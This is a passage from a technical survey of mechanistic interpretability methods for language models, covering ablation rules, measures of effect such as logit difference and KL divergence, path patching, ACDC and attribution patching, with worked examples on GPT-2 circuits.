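The mean is optimal if the loss is squared distance and the rest of the model is linear in the component's output, with coefficients that do not depend on that output. Later layers of a transformer are not linear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may not find the exact minimum. The proof also does not cover partial ablations, which can do less damage because their replacement values may still carry useful information about the prompt.

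### Results on IOI

Li and Janson compared the rules on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time. For the paired prompts, they replaced the names with random, distinct ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this rule's gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
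| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Rank correlation with paired counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% of that from mean ablation and 82% of that from resampling. Taking the zero-ablation figure as the value of the component's information would overstate that value about ninefold.

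The optimal constant's ranking of components was also the closest to the paired counterfactual's. Li and Janson regard the paired counterfactual as probably the best earlier measure of deletion, because prompts that share most of their tokens produce fewer conflicting signals. But the two rules agree less about the size of effects than the medians suggest. The average loss gap is more than eight times as large for the paired counterfactual, so the two rules must differ greatly on a minority of components with large effects.

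The choice also matters for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits under each rule by ablating the connections outside the circuit. At 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under the paired counterfactual, 62% lower than under the mean, and 88% lower than under resampling.

They also compared these circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under the other rules, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the manual circuit contains the right components and had looked worse because of spoofing by the ablated ones. The gap could also have narrowed because trained constants improve weaker circuits more than strong ones.

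### The cost of an optimal constant, and what it can hide

Optimal ablation requires a training run for each component. For circuits, the best constants depend on which other components the experimenter ablates, so a search that tests thousands of candidate circuits cannot train new constants for each one. Li and Janson avoid this by training the constants and the choice of connections together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that optimal ablation takes too long to run on larger models. They instead trained the constants separately and used them in a gradient-based approximation.

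Optimal ablation may also understate how important a component is, because it uses the least damaging constant. In the example, the optimal value gives the first name a probability of 73%, so the model still assigns the right name the higher probability in three quarters of the prompts, despite losing its only source of information about which name is right. The constant encodes how often each answer occurs in the dataset, though it carries no information about the individual prompt. If the first name were always right, a constant of 8 would reproduce the head's output exactly and the loss gap would be zero. Balancing the answers in the dataset reduces this problem.

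*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into small parts, uses a stricter standard. It counts a part as unimportant only if the output stays the same however much of the part is ablated. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also searches for the combination of partial ablations that damages the output most. A part that passes this test is dispensable in a strong sense, but a failure is harder to interpret because an ablation chosen to cause damage may do so through spoofing.

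### Activations that never occur naturally

Even values from real prompts can produce an activation that the model would never compute. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two neurons whose natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. If an experimenter takes the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

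Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention on an internal component creates an unnatural combination of values, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. They think it is better to worry about spoofing, where the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers. Even a natural value can do this, and an unnatural value does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original.

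Grant and colleagues make a similar distinction. A change is harmless for many purposes if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. It is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

They illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of the network's three hidden units have a positive sum. The experimenter takes the activations for an input from class B and adds the difference between the average A activation and the average B activation. For one of the two B inputs, the sum rises from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changes to A. But all of the increase comes from a unit that is silent on every natural input, so the intervention produces the expected answer without using the network's normal way of recognizing class A.

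An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, so a test in one context may miss them. Grant and colleagues reduced the risk of such effects by adding a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the activations more natural without lowering the intervention's accuracy. The penalty does not rule out hidden pathways, and the researchers had no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

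Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. After each of about 1.4 million interventions, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them.

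An activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. These successes tended to involve activations closer to natural ones.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They forced later neurons back into the range they occupy in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

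In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring about ordinary patching, although the test can miss unusual combinations of activations. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change the answer without using the directions that carry the genuine signal. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of its successes depended on unnatural activity. Training also readily produced interventions that used the planted pathways. Optimal ablation constants are also trained on the model's output, so they might use such pathways too, but Liu and Chen did not test this.

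### How ablation details change a circuit's score

A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains when an experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for the IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the details of the test, and the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

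Three of the choices had consistent effects:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Replacing the mean with values resampled from prompts with three unrelated names lowered it, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of distinguishing between positions as Wang and colleagues had done, lowered the score.

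The version that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it ablates connections at specific positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model did. The score rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per sentence template. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for individual prompts instead of dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

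One paper argues that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and demonstrates this in a small transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information unchanged, so the connection is excluded from the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection is included.

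An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms searched for circuits using resampling, or an approximation to it, but scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit. All three algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues searched over connections and scored the results against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

Mueller and colleagues later found the same dependence in trained models. They searched for circuits using paired counterfactuals, means or optimal constants as replacement values, but tested every circuit with paired counterfactuals. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's was 0.03 for circuits found with paired counterfactuals, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. In a small Qwen model, the three distances were much closer together, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16.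 They had expected paired counterfactuals to do best because that search resembles the test, so the result does not show that paired counterfactuals are better for every purpose.

### Matching the rule to the question

- **Can the model do without this component entirely?** Zero ablation answers this literally, which makes it useful for pruning. It also tests parts of the computation that stay the same across the task, such as the mechanism that makes the model output a name in IOI, but a large effect may be mostly spoofing.
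- **Does the task depend on what this component computes differently from prompt to prompt?** The mean over task prompts removes this variation and keeps whatever is constant. Resampling does the same with values the component really produces, at the price of inserting details from another prompt.
- **Does the component carry one particular piece of information?** A paired counterfactual changes only that information, if the pair is well designed. The counterfactual mean removes it without inserting the details of any single prompt.
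- **How well could the model perform if this component stopped responding to the prompt?** The optimal constant gives the best performance possible with a fixed output, provided that training finds it.

If the research question doesn't determine which replacement method to use, repeating the experiment with a second method shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) did this for circuits in five language models, and its conclusions from zero ablation also held with mean ablation.

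## Choosing the measure of effect

A patched run gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce the changes in these logits to one number. The choice of measure can change how components rank, even when the model runs are identical.

### Five measures

Let z(t) be the logit of token t, p(t) its softmax probability, r the right answer, and w a chosen wrong answer.

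| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | All other tokens, and whether r rose or w fell |
| Log-probability | log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp z(t) | Which other tokens gain or lose, and most changes once p(r) is near 1 |
| Probability | p(r) | The same, and most changes when p(r) is near 0 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Σ p_clean(t) × log [p_clean(t) / p(t)] | Whether a change helps or harms the right answer |
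| Accuracy | 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Every change that leaves the top answer the same |

The effect of a denoising patch is the patched value minus the corrupted value. For KL divergence, it is the corrupted value minus the patched value, because a lower value means a better match to the clean run. All five formulas score a single token, so answers of several tokens need other measures.

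Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most because a transformer builds its prediction by adding contributions to the logits. Suppose a head always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. In an IOI sentence that repeats "John", it adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", whatever the other heads contribute. But its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how far the logit of "Mary" was already above or below the others.

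Zhang and Nanda give a second reason for using the logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally increases the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". This makes the logit difference better for studying how the model chooses between names, but a researcher who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all needs another measure.

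### How probability distorts effects

With only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. The table shows how this probability changes when a patch adds 2 to d, for three starting values of d.

| Logit difference | Probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.25% to 1.80% | +1.55 points | +1.98 |
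| −1 to 1 | 26.89% to 73.11% | +46.21 points | +1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.20% to 99.75% | +1.55 points | +0.02 |

The same contribution looks about thirty times as large in the middle row as in the other two. Log-probability avoids this problem when the right answer is much less likely than the alternatives, but it too levels off once that answer is much more likely.

Accuracy is more extreme. If the right answer trails by 2.5 logits and three heads each add 1, restoring any one of them leaves accuracy at 0. If it trails by 0.5, restoring any one of them makes the answer correct, so each head appears decisive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, report the share of predictions that a patch flips, but use the fractional drop in logit difference as their main measure.

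Heimersheim and Nanda show these distortions in one experiment, where GPT-2 medium completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, as its logit passes those of the last few tokens ranked above it. Its probability jumps around layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there, and the probability changes little after layer 18. A researcher who saw only the rank or only the probability could therefore conclude that the model finds the answer around layer 15 or layer 17, respectively.

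Accuracy is better suited to confirmatory tests, where the question is often whether a circuit can do the task. Even then, the experimenter has to decide what counts as correct. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares a circuit's choice with the full model's choice rather than with the true answer. A circuit that is always right would score perfectly against the true answers but would be a poor account of a model that makes mistakes.

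### Where the measure changed the conclusion

Zhang and Nanda compared measures on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the last token of the subject and divided the total by the same sum for the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
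| Noised embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token ranks first on both measures, but its lead nearly disappears with logit difference. With noise, the order reverses. The claim that recall happens mainly at the last subject token therefore depends partly on measuring effects in probability. The nonlinearity in the previous table may explain some of the gap between the measures, since probability enlarges the effect of patches that bring the right answer close to being the top prediction.

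The differences were smaller on the greater-than task. With token replacement, KL divergence identified the same four previously known heads as logit difference, plus one harmful head, while probability missed one of the four.

### Negative components

Probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the model gave the original right answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could reduce that average by more than 0.03.

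The average effect across heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027 to be flagged. Restoring head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, removed most of the right answer's remaining probability, but the effect was only −0.022. Probability can't fall below zero. Logit difference has no such limit, and the head was flagged when that was the measure. It was also flagged with probability as the measure when the corruption was noise, which left the right answer with a probability of 0.13.

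A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the original answer had a probability of 0.0005, and neither negative name mover could be detected using probability as the measure. Noising should be less affected because it starts from the clean run, where the original answer has a probability of about 0.48 and can rise or fall.

Negative components also make whole circuits harder to evaluate. Suppose four heads contribute +2, +1, +1 and −1 to a logit difference of 3. A circuit made of the first two heads also gives 3, so it appears to explain the behaviour completely even though it omits a helpful head and the harmful one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

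Mueller and colleagues respond by separating two goals that researchers often combine under the name "faithfulness". They first define

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. They then calculate f for circuits of many sizes. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, so it rewards methods that find helpful components. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that falls short.

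CMD is meant to give credit for finding harmful components too, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that it can penalise a method for finding them. A method that correctly gives a negative head a large score will include that head in its circuits, which lowers f and raises the distance. In the example above, a circuit with the heads that contribute +2 and −1 has an f of 1/3, while the +2 head alone has an f of 2/3. The +2 head alone is therefore closer to the model's behaviour, even though the two-head circuit contains more of the components that produce it.

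### When damage looks like recovery

The main weakness of logit difference is that it increases whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls. In a corrupted run the wrong answer usually has a large lead, so a patch that only disrupts the model and flattens its output reduces that lead and so raises the logit difference.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "Paris", "Rome" and 1,000 other words with logits of 0. In the clean run, "Paris" has a logit of 12 and "Rome" has a logit of 9. In the corrupted run, "Paris" has 9 and "Rome" has 12.

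| | Corrupted run | Patch that restores "Paris" | Patch that damages the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Logit of "Rome" | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Logit difference | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 4.7% | 49.8% | 1.9% |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.70 |

Both patches recover half of the gap in logit difference, but they differ on the other two measures. The second patch makes "Paris" less likely and moves the output further from the clean run.

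### What KL divergence adds

KL divergence compares the patched run's whole output distribution with the clean run's, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a wrong answer for comparison. A patch can raise it by making the right answer either less likely or more likely than in the clean run.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared measures of effect for ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time and restores any whose removal worsens the chosen measure too much. When an early version maximized logit difference on IOI, the remaining circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the published circuit's was 3.55. They also tried matching the model's logit difference, but the search was unstable because whether it kept a component depended on whether the circuit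 was above or below the target at that point. They called KL divergence the "least flawed" measure they tried, although it worked less well on completing Python documentation.

However, KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the task. If a patch raises the probability of "the" without changing the model's preference between the two names, the divergence still rises. KL divergence doesn't solve every problem with negative components either. In the example with four heads, the incomplete circuit has the same logit difference as the full model, so the divergence is zero if the other logits also match.

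KL divergence can also be unstable when the model is almost certain of its answer, because the formula then includes logarithms of very small probabilities. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports large and erratic KL effects in this situation for a model trained by reinforcement learning, while a gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also reports numerical problems with KL divergence and uses a difference in probabilities instead.

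### Normalization

Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs makes results comparable across prompts, but a badly chosen denominator can create artifacts. Zhang and Nanda found an example in a measure that Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues had used to study arithmetic. One of its terms divides the increase in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run, so a rise from 0.01% to 1% scores 99, while a rise from 30% to 60% scores 1. With token replacement in GPT-J, the probability in the corrupted run was usually tiny, and the measure produced an extremely sharp peak across layers.

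A denominator can also be too large. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) discusses measures based on *loss*, which for a single answer is −log p(r). Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a loss of 0.01, and the corrupted input makes it confidently wrong, with a loss of 8. A circuit that guesses evenly between the two answers has a loss of 0.69, so it recovers (8 − 0.69) / (8 − 0.01) ≈ 91% of the gap. The paper suggests using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline, which would give this circuit a score of zero.

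A high normalized score can also mean that a circuit matches the model poorly. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening suggests the wrong reading). The circuit's preference was far stronger than the model's.

### Averages in which effects cancel

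A circuit may do better than the model on some prompts and worse on others. Whether the average reveals this depends on where the experimenter takes the absolute value:

- average of |circuit's loss − model's loss|
- |average of circuit's loss − average of model's loss|

If the circuit's loss is 1 higher on half the prompts and 1 lower on the other half, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the first in their "average unexplained effect" and warn that the second can be misleadingly low.

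However, they also say cancellation can be useful. In a study of how a model decides which of two animals is bigger, some components may favour the more common word. If half the prompts ask which animal is smaller, this preference helps as often as it harms, so its effects cancel in the average. The second formula is therefore reasonable for claims about average performance, but claims about how the model reaches individual answers require the first formula.

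The score also depends on whether one divides before or after averaging over prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scores tens of thousands of percent on some individual prompts. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that such extreme scores are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the model's own effect is small. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the absolute error is modest.

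This explains the outliers better than it explains the rest of the spread. Miller and colleagues also found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that scores were consistently higher for one order of the names than the other. Plotting the raw logit differences of the circuit and the model for every prompt would avoid the division and show both kinds of error.

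### Measuring an effect inside the network

The measure can be taken inside the model instead of at its output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a name mover's attention to the correct name, the activation of an important neuron, or the projection of an activation onto a direction that represents some property. A sweep that measures name-mover attention would test which heads control where the name movers attend, such as the S-inhibition heads, and later components could not mask the result.

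An experimenter who uses an internal measure, such as a head's attention, has to know beforehand that it matters. A patch could also change the head's attention without changing the answer, for instance if the head reads similar information from the old and new positions. The experimenter therefore has to test separately whether changes in the measure affect the output.

### Reporting several measures

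Calculating another measure takes little extra compute once the model has run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend storing the results in a table with one row per patch and one column per measure. Some disagreements between measures have a likely explanation that the experimenter can check.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference rises, but the right answer's log-probability does not | The patch weakened the wrong answer or damaged the model | The logits of both answers |
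| Probability changes, but logit difference does not | The component affects both answers alike | The total probability of all answers of that type |
| Logit difference changes, but probability barely does | The right answer is near 0% or 100% | Its probability before the patch |
| KL divergence changes, but logit difference does not | The patch affected other tokens | The tokens whose probabilities changed most |
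| Logit difference changes, but accuracy does not | The component makes a partial contribution | The effect of patching it together with others |

Different measures sometimes agree, which is reassuring. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with the similarity of an internal vector to a reference vector, on an instruction-following task in Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons.

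But different measures can also all rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted one as better if it reproduced the model's behaviour more often on new prompts. Among circuits that automated methods found in pretrained language models, KL divergence ranked the worse one higher in 18.0% of pairs, logit difference in 16.4% and probability difference in 17.6%, when the replacement activations came from other prompts. Across three types of ablation, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

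Most of these shared errors were small. The preferred circuit did worse by at least five percentage points in only 144 of the 1,354 cases. The standard of comparison was also a form of accuracy, so some of the disagreements may reflect small changes near a decision threshold. But all three measures came from the same ablated runs, and adding another output measure cannot remove an error that the ablation introduces. Restoring some of the original activations outside the circuits corrected the ranking by KL divergence in 96 of 100 selected cases.

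## Intervening on connections: path patching and attention knockout

When an experimenter patches an attention head, every later component that reads the residual stream can respond to the change. The experiment may therefore show that the head matters without showing which later components use its output. *Path patching* lets the change reach only chosen *receivers*, while all other components read the original value. *Attention knockout* is coarser because it stops one token position from taking any information directly from another in a range of layers.

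### Path patching in four passes

The receiver in a path-patching experiment is usually one of a head's three inputs (its queries, keys or values) or the final residual stream.

The procedure that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI circuit takes four forward passes. To test whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the query of name mover 9.9, for example, an experimenter would:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, which contains three unrelated names, and store the output of 8.6.
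2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the corrupted output of 8.6 and with every other head held at its clean output. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from the resulting residual stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

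The third pass keeps the change from spreading through other heads, and the fourth measures how the altered query affects the answer. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks recompute in the third pass, so a "direct" connection between two heads includes routes through the MLP blocks between them.

"Interpretability in the Wild" applied path patching backwards from the logits, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. With the final residual stream as the receiver, it found the name movers and negative name movers. With the name movers' queries as receivers, it found the S-inhibition heads. Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads identified the previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

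The choice of input matters because one head can have opposite effects through different inputs of another head. Duplicate token heads 3.0 and 0.1 help the model through the values of the S-inhibition heads but appear to hurt it through their keys. Patching the whole output of either head would combine these effects.

### Separating mediation from direct influence

Suppose a later head B reads the output of head A. The table gives hypothetical changes in logit difference when the experimenter corrupts only A's connection to the model's output, only A's connection to B, or A's whole output.

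| Relation | A to output | A to B | Whole output of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B mediates A's influence | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| B amplifies A's direct influence | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| B cancels A's direct influence | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Ordinary patching gives the same result in the first two cases and misses A entirely in the third. Path patching distinguishes all three. The two separate effects add up to the total effect only if the network responds linearly and A has no other route to the output, so a mismatch suggests an interaction or a missing path.

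Holding other heads fixed can also hide effects the experimenter wants to measure. The outputs of later name movers depend on those of earlier ones, so when Wang and colleagues wanted the full effect of changing the S-inhibition signal, they went back to ordinary patching and let all the later heads respond.

### Giving every path its own input

Testing connections one at a time doesn't establish whether a whole set of them accounts for a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalized path patching to answer this question. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

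A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

Both f₁ and the output use A, so changing A for one of them would change it for the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy every shared node until each user has its own copy, which leaves each path with a separate input:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. A hypothesis specifies the *important* paths, which receive the *reference* input, while all other paths receive a *counterfactual* input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. To test the claim that f₁ does not use f₀, the experimenter changes only x₃.

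For instance, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. The normal output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₃ to 0 gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, so f₁ depends on f₀. Patching f₀ everywhere would instead give 1² + 0 + 1 = 2, because it also removes f₀'s direct contribution to the output.

Each block doubles the number of paths, since a path can pass through the block or skip it. A network with 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks has 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, before counting heads and token positions separately. The experimenter can still describe a hypothesis by listing the few important paths, because all the others share one counterfactual input.

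The *average unexplained effect* measures how far the hypothesis is from the truth. It is the average difference between the model's normal output and its output when the unimportant paths receive the counterfactual input. Dividing by the average effect of changing every path puts it on a common scale:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

In the example, the unexplained effect is 12 − 4 = 8. Changing every input to 0 gives an output of 0, so the total effect is 12 and the hypothesis explains 1 − 8/12, or 33%, of it. The proportion can fall below zero if changing only some of the paths affects the output more than changing all of them.

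### How much of induction the minimal mechanism explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on *induction*, the continuation of text that has occurred before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". Elhage and colleagues had described a minimal mechanism with two heads. A previous token head records at the position of "athan" that "N" came before it. At the last "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to a position with that record and copies the token there.

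The test model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. One first-layer head, 0.0, attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads, 1.5 and 1.6, acted as induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the absolute change in loss at each token in 100,000 web texts. On their scale, a hypothesis scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as assuming that the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% if the loss is unchanged on every example.

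| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal mechanism | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With positional paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

The minimal mechanism assumes that the induction heads read the current token directly from its embedding. But several first-layer heads attend to the token at their own position and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. Under the positional hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values can use these copies too, and their keys can receive the preceding token through any first-layer head.

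The keys improved least, which suggested that the heads match more than one earlier token. Allowing matches of up to three tokens raised the combined figure to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens where the patched model's loss was wrong and concluded that head 1.5 also repeats words that are likely to recur, whether or not the context matches. Adding the paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%.

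The low initial score shows that these heads use much more than the two-head mechanism describes, though it doesn't refute the mechanism. Even a high score would show only that the chosen paths are sufficient. For example, if a model decides by a majority vote among identical heads, the paths through any majority fully explain the decision, even though the model uses all the heads.

### Searching thousands of connections

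These researchers chose each path by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. Testing each one on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take at least 32 million forward passes. Larger models have more connections. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B, even with the earlier layers left out.

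Discarding unpromising heads before path patching can save compute. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) scores heads by the size of their weights and by how much their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. Pruning with this score and a more conventional one removed 56% of the search space on average. Path patching on the remaining heads took 60% to 93% less compute than a full search and found circuits that performed about as well. Pruning alone can't replace path patching, because in GPT-2 small it needed larger circuits to reach the same performance, and those circuits still lacked about 14% of the heads that path patching had found.

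*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards through the network from the output. At each component, ACDC replaces the incoming connections one at a time with their corrupted values and measures the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If replacing a connection raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes that connection permanently. Each later test therefore runs on the network without the removed connections.

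On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the set included all five types of component in their circuit. In another experiment, the result depended on the order in which ACDC tested the connections. ACDC also needs a forward pass for every connection it tests, which limits its use on large models.

### Estimating effects from gradients

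*Attribution patching* replaces these separate runs with a linear estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) · gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, changes with the activation. One backward pass calculates it for every activation in the network, and adding a forward pass on each of the two prompts gives an estimate of the effect of patching every component. This saves the most runs when the components are small, because there are more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would otherwise need its own run.

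The same three passes can score connections. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This works because the sender's output is one term in the sum that makes up the receiver's input.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) extend the linear estimate to a whole path. If the attention weights stay fixed, a path through two heads multiplies the activation by their weight matrices in turn. Working backwards from a logit difference gives a direction at the start of the path, and the dot product of the activation with this direction estimates the path's contribution. Layer normalization barely affected these directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the versions with and without it. But because the attention weights are fixed, the estimate leaves out any influence through queries and keys.

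Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to rank components and then patching the highest-ranked ones. Patching rules out components that the estimates overrate, but it can't recover important components ranked near the bottom, so the team concentrated on those.

### Where the estimates fail

One cause of missed components is *saturated* attention, where a head puts almost all its weight on one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.998. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers this weight to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But at a difference of 6, the gradient of the weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025, so the estimated change is 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.015, more than thirty times too small.

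Another cause is cancellation. If a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, its total effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, addresses both problems:

- For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two further forward passes.
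- For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the component in the example scores 10 instead of 0.1.

In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement on prompts about cities came from the correction for queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues also patched random groups of the low-ranked components to get a statistical limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be.

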